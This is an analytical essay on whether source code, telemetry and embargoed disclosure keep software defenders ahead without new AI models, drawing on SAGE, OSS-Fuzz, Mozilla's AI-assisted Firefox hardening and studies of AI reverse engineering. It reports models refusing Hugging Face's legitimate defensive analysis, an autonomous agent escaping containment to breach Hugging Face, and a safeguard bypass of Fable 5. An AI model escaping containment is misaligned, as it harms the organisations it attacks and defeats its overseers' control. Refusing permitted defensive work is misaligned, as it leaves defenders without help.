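# Can source code, telemetry and embargoed disclosure keep software defenders ahead without new AI models?

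## What defenders hold, and the claim that a training halt would disarm them

Computer security is largely a contest over mistakes in software. Every large program contains some, and a few of them, called vulnerabilities or flaws, let an outsider make the program do something its owner did not allow. Defenders, who include the companies and volunteers who make software and the people who run it, want to find and repair these flaws, while criminals and spies want to find and use them. Both sides now use AI models that can read code and find its weak points, and the strongest models became much better at this during 2026.

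In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called for the AI industry to slow down (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). A training halt would go further. It means an agreed stop to training more capable frontier models (the strongest general-purpose AI systems), though existing models would remain. Opponents of a slowdown worry about competition with China (Lee, 2026, *Dark models*). Another objection applies even if every country keeps to the agreement. The argument is that a halt would mainly disarm defenders, because they need to find software flaws and AI models can find them.

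One answer is that software makers hold three things attackers normally lack: the source code and the systems that build it, reports from users' machines, and early private notice of flaws. Those advantages may keep defenders ahead with the testing tools, human experts and trained AI models available on the day a training halt begins. Keeping ahead here means fixing flaws on users' machines before attackers use them. A maker has not kept ahead if it only knows about a flaw, or if it has published a fix that half its customers have yet to install.

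### The life of a vulnerability

Suppose a programmer at a company that sells a photo viewer writes a routine that copies a picture's caption into a space meant for 200 characters. She forgets to check how long the caption is. Her colleagues glance over the change and approve it. The automatic tests pass because none includes a long caption. The build system, which turns source code into the finished product, includes the routine in the next release.

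Before a product is released, attackers have no copy of it, while the company has white-box access, meaning it can see the program's source code, build system, tests and design notes. An engineer can read the code and notice a missing check. She can also use fuzzing, which automatically tests a program with many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. Fuzzing works far better on a test version that includes a sanitizer, a checker that stops the program when it misuses memory and shows which line was at fault. Without a sanitizer, an overlong caption might spill into neighbouring memory with no visible effect, and the test would carry on. Building a version with a sanitizer normally requires the source code, so much of the benefit of having that code comes before release.

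Suppose nobody looks for the flaw. The viewer ships to several million machines, and the flaw stays in it for six years. Attackers can buy a copy, which gives them black-box access, meaning they see only the running product. A patient expert can also take the shipped file apart, but it lacks the names, comments and tests that make source code legible. One of the attackers may find the flaw and write an exploit, a working method or program that uses it. The company then has a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers know or use before a fix is available. Once the attacks begin, the company has fallen behind on this flaw.

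The company can still notice an attack through its second advantage, telemetry. This is data that installed software or devices send back to their maker, such as crash reports. Exploits misfire on some machines, and a misfire can show up as a kind of crash the company has never seen. More generally, attackers commonly have to take several actions to complete an attack, and each action is an opportunity for detection, according to the October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert assessment with government backing. Telemetry of this kind comes too late for the first victims, but it can protect later ones.

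An outside researcher may instead report the flaw to the company privately and publish it only after a fix or a deadline, which is called coordinated disclosure. If other companies have copied the same routine into their own products, the company may tell them too, under an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows agrees to keep the flaw secret while they prepare a fix. This private notice is the third advantage, but nobody knows how long it will last. Someone may leak the secret, or an attacker may find the flaw independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. Rediscovery becomes more likely the longer the embargo lasts.

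The fix might be one line of code, but it needs a lot of testing to check that it breaks nothing else. When the company publishes the new version, the flaw receives a CVE, the standard public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability, and anyone can compare the two versions to see what changed. This begins the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. Some machines update overnight. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier points out that large organisational software takes longer, because an update can break the systems around it and customers want to test it first. Much of the software in cameras, cars and other connected devices has no security team, and some of it cannot be updated at all.

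So the last user of the photo viewer may install the fix years after the first, or never. Meanwhile, attackers know exactly which mistake to look for, and the maker's inside knowledge does not protect a machine that nobody has updated. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that many security leaders in 2026 consider the process of finding, disclosing and patching flaws in sequence over weeks and months "fundamentally broken".

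### What is private and what anyone can see

The photo viewer was closed source. Much of the world's software is open source, meaning its makers publish the code for anyone to read and reuse, and this puts them in a quite different position from the photo viewer's maker.

| What the maker works with | Closed-source product | Open-source project |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Private, barring a leak or theft | Public |
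| Build system and tests | Private | Usually public |
| Telemetry | Private, if the maker collects any | Many projects collect none |
| Reports of new flaws | Private until disclosure | Private until disclosure, or until the fix appears in the public code |
| The fix | Visible on release, in compiled form | Visible as readable code, sometimes before users can install it |

Attackers therefore have the same white-box access to an open-source project as its defenders. Schneier expects attackers to target open-source software most heavily for this reason, including the open-source libraries in commercial products. Most closed-source products contain some open-source code, so attackers can read part of their source too.

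He also expects AI tools to become good enough soon to find flaws in a shipped product without its source code. If he is right, keeping source code secret will protect software less as newer models arrive. That is a reason for a halt, which would prevent further loss of protection, but it would help only if the models already trained are not good enough to find these flaws.

### Stopping training, withdrawing a model, limiting its users

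Much of the evidence in this argument comes from events other than training halts, such as a US government order in June 2026 that restricted access to existing models. In April, Anthropic had released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, to a fixed set of critical infrastructure companies through Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards around cybersecurity and some other subjects. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon told senior White House officials on 12 June about a way around those safeguards. The same day, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the letter containing the order came from the Commerce Department, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down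 Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*). Its other models kept running. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 before then under a separate approval (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*).

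Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the bypass as essentially a request that the model read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. Defenders make the same kind of request in ordinary white-box maintenance. Anthropic also reported that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the flaws shown in the demonstration.

A training halt would leave every current model in service, whereas a withdrawal takes away a tool that defenders already use. Under a halt, defenders would lose the next model and whatever it would have found. The withdrawal of two models for nineteen days, while weaker ones stayed on sale, is therefore poor evidence about a halt lasting years.

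Limits on who may use a model, or for what, cause a third kind of harm. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built with OpenAI technology escaped its containment and breached Hugging Face, a New York company. When Hugging Face tried to use AI to analyse the attack data, the leading American models refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, as ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reports in *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns*. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that defenders everywhere need "more powerful models without restrictions". The episode supports removing restrictions much better than it supports building more powerful models, because the obstacle was a refusal and an existing model did the analysis.

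### The disarmament claim and the people behind it

In his June 2026 essay *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe draws on a long career in security to argue that better AI offers defenders a great deal and attackers rather little. Before AI, whenever a company he worked for tested its defences by having people try to break in, the testers reached their objectives "to an alarming degree". He says every organisation has accumulated risks that its engineers have no time to fix, and attackers could already generally get in when they chose to. For defenders, he imagines a hundred AI agents for every human security engineer, finding bugs and misconfigurations and eventually repairing them without human help. When he wrote, he saw no surge in successful attacks from AI, but that was a month before the Hugging Face breach.

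Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, reach a similar conclusion from the economics of attacks. Skilled labour used to be scarce, so attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or ran crude tools against thousands. An AI agent can tailor attacks to thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, and it needs to succeed only occasionally to pay for itself. Safeguards inside models do not stop attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Zhuo and colleagues therefore call offensive AI "essential defensive infrastructure" and argue that defenders need hacking agents of their own. They would confine these agents to closely audited simulated networks and use them to teach purely defensive agents.

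The case against a halt can go further than either of them took it. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months; the Stimson Center cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate of six to nine. If a halt stops the best models from improving but lets the others catch up, defenders lose their lead in model quality within a year, and attackers keep their copies for good. A halt may also come at a bad time. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that AI favours attackers in the near term, because it can easily cut the steps needed to write exploits and deceive people, but not those needed to monitor, coordinate and repair. Conditions become more favourable for defence later, so a halt would hold AI at the stage that favours attackers.

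That last argument is an inference from the Academies' findings, and the argument about catching up is also an inference. Saxe never mentions a training halt in his June essay. He argues there against the withdrawal of a released model, heavy safeguards, and the practice of passing cybersecurity questions to weaker models. He comes closest to discussing a halt in his July piece, where he writes that stopping the spread of capabilities will not work and would require a degree of cooperation that the United States and China have failed to reach on other matters. He is doubting that a restriction would hold, which is a separate question from whether it would hurt defenders if it did. He also allows that locking down a frontier model may someday make sense, if the evidence supports it.

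Zhuo and colleagues consider a stall in AI progress and name regulatory pressure as one possible cause. They concede that in that case the most severe cyber risks "may never materialize" and simpler safeguards could remain sufficient. They still argue that planning on a stall is reckless, because progress has often resumed suddenly, and that current models already strain existing defences. Their warning about sudden progress applies to a plateau that people merely hope for, but less well to an agreed and enforced halt, unless somebody secretly broke it.

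Part of Zhuo and colleagues' request is also out of date. In February 2026 they listed agents trained to discover zero-days as "underexplored", but by April Anthropic had Mythos, which can find them. A halt beginning now would leave that capability in defenders' hands. It might forbid the next step Zhuo and colleagues want, which is further training of agents in simulated networks, where each attempted attack plainly succeeds or fails. The drafters of a halt would have to decide whether giving an existing model more practice at hacking counts as training a more capable frontier model. An attacker with an open-weight model could ignore their decision and do the same training in private.

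### The white-box reply

The reply is that a software maker keeps its source code, telemetry and private vulnerability reports, and can still change the product, whether or not anyone trains another model. An attacker can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it, but a defender who finds it can repair the code and, in Schneier's words, "deny it to attackers forever". *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes defenders' control over which systems to create and which code to deploy as a crucial asymmetry in their favour. Saxe also grants that defenders "control the software and infrastructure under attack" and can check them with AI before release.

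None of these writers concludes that the advantages are enough without new models, and some lean the other way. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* rates the advantage from AI code review as small for now, because most code in use is old and the models of 2025 were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. It predicts that the advantage will grow as AI takes part in design from the start. The National Academies see a structural advantage in defenders' view of their own systems, but they tie it to continuous, AI-driven defence that nobody has finished building.

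The main question is how much of that future needs better models, and some of it plainly does not. Automated repair was already working in tests before Mythos. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Planted flaws may be easier than natural ones, so these figures indicate what existing tools can do but are not a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the balance between attack and defence depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. It gives the example of operators in critical sectors who hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check their quality, a worry attackers do not share. A standard for those checks could be written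 during a training halt.

Saxe's own list of what lets attackers in supports the same conclusion. It includes administrative pages exposed to the internet, accounts without a second login check, excessive privileges, broken logging, and the patch gap, meaning old software with known flaws. An organisation does not need a model stronger than today's to install an existing update, although a stronger one might help it test the update faster. The Academies' warning about timing can also be used to argue for a pause. If attackers' abilities are growing faster than defenders can adapt, pausing that growth gives defenders time. The Academies make a similar point about controls on model access and hardware exports, which they think may gain time but not last.

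The reply is weakest for makers who have the source code and little else. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) raises concerns about software unlike what models learned from, such as industrial control systems, medical devices and custom-built financial systems. Giving the largest vendors early access was sensible because it let them patch first, but it did nothing for a small firm whose engineers have never run a fuzzer on their own product. That firm would keep its white-box access under a halt, but it would still have no one to use it.

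## Windows 7 and Firefox: what developers found by testing their own code

Software makers were testing their products automatically long before AI models could read code. While developing Windows 7, released in 2009, Microsoft used a tool called SAGE, which involved no AI model and found many flaws that other tests had missed. In 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed flaws that two successive AI models had found in code its engineers had been testing for two decades. These cases give some idea of what a software maker can do without new models and what a newer model adds when the maker already tests heavily.

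### Fuzzing, sanitizers and symbolic execution

The simplest way to fuzz the photo viewer is to take an ordinary picture file, change a few bytes at random, open the result and see whether the viewer crashes. This wastes a lot of effort because most of the damaged files fail some early check, and the viewer rejects them without running the code that comes after it.

Coverage-guided fuzzing wastes less, because it keeps track of which parts of the program each file reaches. An engineer builds a version of the viewer with a small counter at every branch in the code, and the fuzzer repeats a loop:

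1. Pick a file from a collection of samples.
2. Change it slightly.
3. Run the viewer on it and read the counters.
4. If the file reached code that no earlier file reached, add it to the collection. Otherwise discard it.
5. If the viewer failed, save the file for an engineer.

Each file in the collection becomes a starting point for others, so the tests gradually get deeper into the program.

A sanitizer makes more of the failures visible. The widely used AddressSanitizer surrounds each block of memory with forbidden strips and checks every read and write against a map of what the program may touch. It reports an error when an overlong caption runs past its 200-character space into the next strip. It also sets aside memory that the program has given back, which exposes code that goes on using it, a common mistake called a use-after-free. Serebryany and colleagues (2012), in *AddressSanitizer*,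 measured an average slowdown of 73%, which is tolerable in testing. But the tool only detects misuse of memory, so it would report nothing if the viewer showed one customer's photos to another.

Some checks defeat random testing almost completely. Suppose the viewer reads a 32-bit number *x* from the file and goes on to the caption only if 3*x* + 7 = 3,000,007. One value in about 4.3 billion passes. A fuzzer trying a thousand random values a second would need about 50 days on average, and the counters would not help, because a near miss reaches the same code as a wild guess. (They do help if the program compares a four-letter marker one letter at a time. Each correct letter then reaches new code, so a fuzzer that works on the right letter needs about 256 tries for each, or roughly a thousand in all.)

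Symbolic execution handles the equation easily. It treats *x* as an unknown, follows a run of the viewer and records the condition that decided each branch. Here the run failed because 3*x* + 7 was not 3,000,007. The tool reverses that condition and passes it to a constraint solver, a program for solving equations and inequalities, which returns *x* = 1,000,000. A file with that value gets past the check.

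Symbolic execution requires a lot of computation. Thirty independent yes-or-no checks create more than a billion possible paths through a program, and following one path symbolically takes far longer than running it. Solvers also fail on cryptographic calculations designed to be irreversible. Testers therefore use symbolic execution selectively and rely on fuzzing for the rest.

### SAGE and Windows 7

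*Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) describes SAGE, a tool that makes symbolic execution work on large Windows programs. SAGE starts with a valid file and records every machine instruction the program executes while reading it. It then replays the recording, treating the file's bytes as unknowns, and collects the conditions on those bytes that led the program down that path. It reverses these conditions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones fixed, and solves each resulting set to produce a new file. A single slow analysis can yield thousands of new files. SAGE runs them all, checks for crashes, and continues from the file that reached the most new code.

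SAGE's developers tested it on a flaw in how Windows read animated cursors, which attackers had exploited in 2007 and which Microsoft's own fuzzing and code-analysis tools had missed. Without any information about the file format, SAGE produced a crashing file in 7 hours 36 minutes on one processor core, after 7,706 tests. Because the flaw was already known, this result is weaker evidence than the more than 30 new bugs that SAGE found in Windows applications already on sale.

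Godefroid, Levin and Molnar reported in *SAGE* (2012) that Microsoft had run the tool day and night since 2008 on a hundred or more machines, for over 300 machine-years in total. They credited it with roughly a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. SAGE usually ran after the other methods, so the bugs it found were generally ones they had missed. However, the one-third figure comes from the tool's own developers, and it excludes flaws in network code and bugs found by human reviewers.

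SAGE's developers call their method "whitebox fuzzing" because it looks inside the program as it runs. But SAGE works on machine code, which every buyer of Windows receives. They chose machine code partly because Microsoft's products used many languages and build systems, and partly because source code could be hard to get, even from another group at Microsoft. So SAGE found these bugs without Microsoft's private source code, though the company's engineers needed that code to fix them.

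Computing power wasn't much of a barrier either. A government or a well-funded criminal group could afford a hundred machines. Anyone can collect sample pictures and documents from the web, though Microsoft's teams had an advantage with formats they had designed themselves. The tool was private, but its method was published more than a year before Windows 7 went on sale.

Microsoft could test each internal build of Windows 7 months or years before outsiders had a copy. Flaws it fixed at that stage never reached customers, so there was no patch gap and no published fix for attackers to study. This advantage applied mainly to new code. Windows 7 inherited much of its code from Windows Vista, which attackers could already buy and study, and Microsoft released a public test version in January 2009, nine months before the finished product. For the inherited code, Microsoft's advantage was that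 it searched hard for flaws and could fix the ones it found. Defenders would keep both advantages if the training of new AI models stopped.

### The open-source counterpart

Open-source projects usually cannot test in private for years, because their code is public as they write it. Google began OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to give important projects free, continuous fuzzing. Volunteers or Google engineers write small programs that feed inputs to one part of a project. Google runs these programs with sanitizers, reports failures privately to the maintainers and checks the repairs. According to Google, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects by May 2025.

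Attackers can run the same fuzzers on the same code. OSS-Fuzz helps defenders mostly because somebody pays for the machines and runs the tests every day, often soon after a developer changes the code. It would continue under a halt, and it has a lot left to do. In *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), Google reported that AI models had written new test programs for OSS-Fuzz, which led to 26 new vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and had probably been there for two decades. Fuzzers had run on OpenSSL for years, but no test program written by people had reached that code. The models of 2024, which are weak by current standards, wrote one that did.

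### Firefox in 2026

Firefox's source code is public, and few programs have been tested more. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes decades of fuzzing, automated code analysis and security review. Anthropic researchers therefore chose Firefox as a difficult test for Claude Opus 4.6, and they spent two weeks on it in January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reports Claude Opus 4.6 Discovered 22 New Vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026).

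The researchers began with the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the model reported a use-after-free within twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had confirmed and submitted that flaw, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla asked them to stop checking each result and send everything. In total, they scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent 112 reports.

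Mozilla treated 22 of the 112 as security flaws, 14 of them high-severity. Some of the other 90 bugs were of a kind that fuzzing normally finds, but the model also found types of logic error that fuzzers had missed. Most of the fixes went into Firefox 148 on 24 February. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, told Axios that his colleagues had mobilised as they would for a security incident (*Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

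Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Grinstead and two colleagues describe the system in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). It gives a model one part of the code, tells it that the code contains a bug, and asks for a test that triggers it. The model reads the code, forms a guess, writes a test and runs it. If the test doesn't trigger a bug, the model can revise the guess or drop it. Many copies work in parallel on different files. Other parts of the system remove duplicates and track each bug. Engineers decide how serious each bug is, then write, review and ship the fix.

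The engineers began with Opus 4.6 and switched to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic gave them access. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws Mythos had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, meaning ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 moderate, because a victim would have to do something unusual to trigger them, and 11 low.

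Mozilla rates a flaw from its symptoms, often a sanitizer's report, without trying to build an exploit, so a high rating does not mean that an attacker could take over the browser. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, a sealed-off process with few permissions, so an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could write exploits. After several hundred attempts costing about $4,000, the model had produced working exploits for only two flaws, and those worked only in a test version without the sandbox.

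#### False reports

Mozilla had tried AI code review before with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be useful. The newer system avoids most false alarms because a model has to produce a test that breaks something. Mozilla gives no rate for the false reports that still get through.

Josh Aas describes a similar change at other projects in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from ISRG, the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. He writes that an open-source project receiving AI reports in 2025 could expect most of them to be worthless, while in 2026 each one probably described a real bug. He adds that the models still often misjudge how serious a flaw is, so somebody has to assess that.

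#### What fuzzing had missed

Mozilla published a dozen of the bug reports early as a sample. One flaw had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. A third needed a table with more than 65,535 rows, and fuzzers had missed it for years even though the file that triggers it is tiny. Several depended on an exact sequence of events in distant parts of the browser. A fuzzer making small random changes is unlikely to produce such a sequence, and coverage counters give it little guidance because each part of the code may have run many times in some other order.

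Weaknesses in the sandbox are especially hard to find by fuzzing. Mozilla looks for them by letting the model alter the browser's source code. The model can then simulate an attacker who already controls the process that displays a web page, and test the next barrier. This is full white-box testing, but Firefox is open source, so an attacker with a comparable model could do the same.

The engineers also looked at the models' failed attempts. In earlier years, outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times with variations on one technique. Mozilla responded by changing the browser's design to block the whole technique, and the 2026 logs contain many attempts that failed because of that change. Only a program's developer can make that kind of change for all its users, and Mozilla made this one before it had either model.

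### How much of the increase came from the model

The twelvefold increase from 22 flaws to 271 may not be due to the change of model alone. The code and the developers were much the same in both cases, but a good deal else was different.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the search | Anthropic's researchers | Mozilla's engineers |
| Length of the search | Two weeks | Not given by Mozilla |
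| Code covered | Nearly 6,000 C++ files | Not given by Mozilla |
| Security flaws fixed | 22 in Firefox 148 | 271 in Firefox 150 |
| Of these, high severity | 14 | 180 |

The way flaws were counted is the least serious of the problems. High-severity flaws rose by a factor of about thirteen, slightly more than the total, so trivial bugs do not explain the increase.

Effort matters more, since Mozilla had built a system for its own code in the meantime and over 100 people contributed code to the wider effort. Mozilla credits both better models and much better techniques for using them, but does not try to separate the two. The comparison is also biased against Mythos, because Opus 4.6 went first and presumably found some of the easier flaws. Only a trial with the same system, files and budget for both models would show how much each cause contributed, and Mozilla has not published one.

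Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. Mythos found 271 of them in Firefox 150, and outsiders reported 41. Roughly a third of the other 111 also came from Mythos, a third from other models in the same system, and a third from fuzzing and other methods. Mythos therefore found about 308, or nearly three quarters of the total. Everything else found about 115, which is still more than the 20 to 30 security bugs Mozilla fixed in total in a typical month of 2025.

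So even without Mythos, Mozilla would have fixed about four to six times as many flaws as in an ordinary month of 2025. The true figure is probably higher, because Opus 4.6 would have found some of the 271 if Mythos had not. The increase still depended on AI, since other models found one third of the 111 and some of the outsiders probably used AI too. Fixes were already above the ordinary 2025 level in the two months before April. Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April* gives 61 for February and 76 for March, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI uncovers over 100 security vulnerabilities in Firefox* attributes 22 of February's 52 Firefox CVEs to Opus 4.6.

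If a halt on new AI models had begun in March 2026, Mozilla would have kept a system that was already finding far more bugs than a year earlier, but it would have missed a large share of the bugs it found in April. This is good evidence that defenders benefit from new models, but weaker evidence about a halt beginning now, because Mythos already exists.

The case also offers little evidence about secret source code, because Firefox's code is public. Mozilla's private advantages were early access to Mythos, which Anthropic controlled, and its bug reports, which it normally keeps secret for months after a fix. Mozilla could also ship a fix to hundreds of millions of people, and attackers can't undo that fix on an updated machine.

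### Are the flaws running out?

In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded from the Mythos results that "the defects are finite" and that defenders are getting the means to find them all.

Holley argues that attackers have benefited from the gap between the flaws that machines can find and those that only people can. An attacker can spend months of expert work on finding one flaw, while a defender has to find them all. He says Mythos has closed this gap, since his team knows of no type of flaw that a human can find and the model cannot. He doubts that future models will discover kinds of flaw that nobody can understand now, because an elite researcher could have found every flaw Mythos did, and because engineers design software like Firefox in separate parts so that people can reason about it.

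If he is right, the case against a halt becomes much weaker, because defenders would already have a model that can find every vulnerability worth finding and would need only time and engineers to finish the work.

But finding flaws of every type is much easier than finding every flaw. A model might be able to recognise any use-after-free and still overlook hundreds in a program with millions of lines. The number of flaws is also finite only if the code doesn't change, and developers change Firefox every day. Holley concedes in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to follow, and that the difficulty of finding flaws might then increase faster than the tools improve. Mozilla plans to have a model scan each change as it arrives, which existing models can do.

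Later releases partly test his claim, but comparing their CVE counts requires care. Until the autumn, Mozilla grouped most of the flaws its own staff found, so Firefox 150 had 316 of them under three CVEs. Mozilla (2026) still grouped them this way in Firefox 154. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), published on 13 October, gives each flaw its own entry. Since September, Mozilla has also released new versions more often, about every two weeks in October and November, so each version contains fixes from a shorter period. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain both changes and warn that CVE counts alone are a poor measure of security.

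Under the new counting method, Firefox 159 had 167 fixes on 27 October (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Firefox 160 had 99 on 10 November (窓の杜, *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース*, 2026). A small update a week later fixed two more high-severity flaws, which *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (Mozilla, 2026) credits to Mozilla's own staff. Firefox 161 had 110 fixes on 24 November (窓の杜, *Mozilla、「Firefox 161」を正式リリース*, 2026).

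That makes at least 211 flaws for November, about half of April's total and seven to ten times the monthly rate of 2025. Mozilla was also still finding serious flaws. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159 (65%) as high severity, compared with 66% of the Mythos flaws in April.

Outsiders also kept finding serious flaws after the April clean-up. In June, Mozilla (2026) credited several independent researchers with high-severity flaws in Firefox 152. In its October list, it credited Amy Burnett of OpenAI with at least six more, most of them in the JavaScript engine, where Anthropic had started its search nine months earlier. In November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously undisclosed Firefox flaws (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

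Mozilla wrote in May that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden flaws, and in November it clearly still had not. Newer models may be finding flaws that Mythos missed, in which case a halt to new models would leave those flaws in place. Or Mozilla may have been working through code that nobody had scanned, which existing models could go on doing for years. Some of the flaws may also be in code that developers wrote after April. We can't tell these explanations apart from the published counts. It would help to run one model repeatedly over a fixed version of Firefox, with the same effort each time, and measure how quickly the number of new finds falls.

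The counts also depend on how fast engineers can repair flaws. A flaw is counted when Mozilla ships a repair, so a steady hundred or so per release may partly reflect how many repairs the engineers can finish in two weeks. The Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, thinks AI is moving at a pace that lets his engineers repair the flaws before attackers use them. If repair has become the bottleneck, a stronger model that only finds more flaws would lengthen Mozilla's repair queue without protecting users any sooner.

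## Finding flaws without the source: experiments with AI agents

SAGE could work on compiled Windows programs because it did not have to understand them. AI models search for flaws more as human reviewers do, by reading code and guessing where a mistake might be. Unless someone has stolen the source, an attacker using a model on a closed-source product has to work from the compiled program, which is much harder to read. Researchers have begun to measure how much harder this makes finding flaws by giving AI agents (models that can run tools and act on the results) different amounts of information about a program.

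### What compiling removes

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Suppose the photo viewer contains this short routine, which works out how much of a caption to display:

```c
/* The box under a photo holds 200 characters. */
int visible_length(struct photo *p) {
    if (p->caption_length > BOX_SIZE)
        return BOX_SIZE;
    return p->caption_length;
}
```

The compiled file, or binary, contains only numbers that stand for instructions. A decompiler is a program that turns those instructions back into something like source code. It might produce this:

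```c
int FUN_00401a30(long param_1) {
    int iVar1 = *(int *)(param_1 + 24);
    if (iVar1 > 200)
        iVar1 = 200;
    return iVar1;
}
```

The two versions do the same thing, but the second lacks the comment and the names of the routine, the photo and the limit. It refers to a number stored 24 bytes into some data, without showing that the data is a photo or that the number is the length of a caption. A reader can see that the result never exceeds 200, but not why 200 matters or what else in the program depends on it.

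Large programs lose some of their structure too. As Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, explain, compilers rearrange code to make it run faster. They copy short routines into the places that use them, write loops out in full and change the order of instructions. A routine as small as this one would probably vanish into its neighbours. Some binaries still carry symbols, a list of the names of routines and where each one starts, but makers often strip the symbols out before release. (Microsoft publishes many of the symbols for Windows, because outside developers need them to debug their own programs.)

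In 2025, many models missed flaws in decompiled code. In *VulBinLLM*, Hussain, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave decompiled code to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Four noticed an error in a short routine for multiplying matrices, but none found a textbook flaw that lets an outsider run commands. Older detection programs, which inspect code without running it, also tend to perform worse or fail on decompiled code, according to *VulDec* (2026).

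### How well people and models read binaries

Reverse engineering, or working out what a program does from its binary, used to take years to learn. In *Decompiling the synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices and 24 experts reverse-engineered two small programs. An AI assistant raised the rate at which novices understood the programs by about 98%, which brought them level with the experts. The experts gained little, and the assistant sometimes misled people with invented details. The default assistant was GPT-4o, a model from 2024 (*Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, 2025). So even a model that is now very old made this skill available to many more people, including attackers.

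In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) then gave the same two programs to nine models working alone and graded them on the same seven points of understanding. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 did about as well as the ten best human analysts. These models took about 11 minutes per program, while the analysts took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

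The researchers also changed the decompiler so that it secretly returned the original source code, and kept everything else the same. Average scores across the nine models rose by 0.80 points on one program and 0.58 on the other. The three models that Doria and colleagues class as frontier models showed no significant gain. The experiment may have missed a benefit to these models, because two of the three already scored 6 or more out of 7 and had almost no room to improve. On one program the frontier group's average rose by about a point, more than the open-weight group's, but with five runs per model that could easily be chance.

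Those programs were small. In February 2026, Grabowski and colleagues tried something closer to real software with a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) called BinaryAudit. They hid backdoors, meaning secret ways in for an outsider, in open-source network programs, compiled the programs without symbols and asked agents to find the backdoors with free reverse-engineering tools. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 49%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44%. On clean binaries, the models falsely reported problems 28% of the time. In one case, Opus 4.6 found the right routine but then wrongly classified it as a normal feature. The program's developers would have had less trouble, since they could have looked up who added the routine and when.

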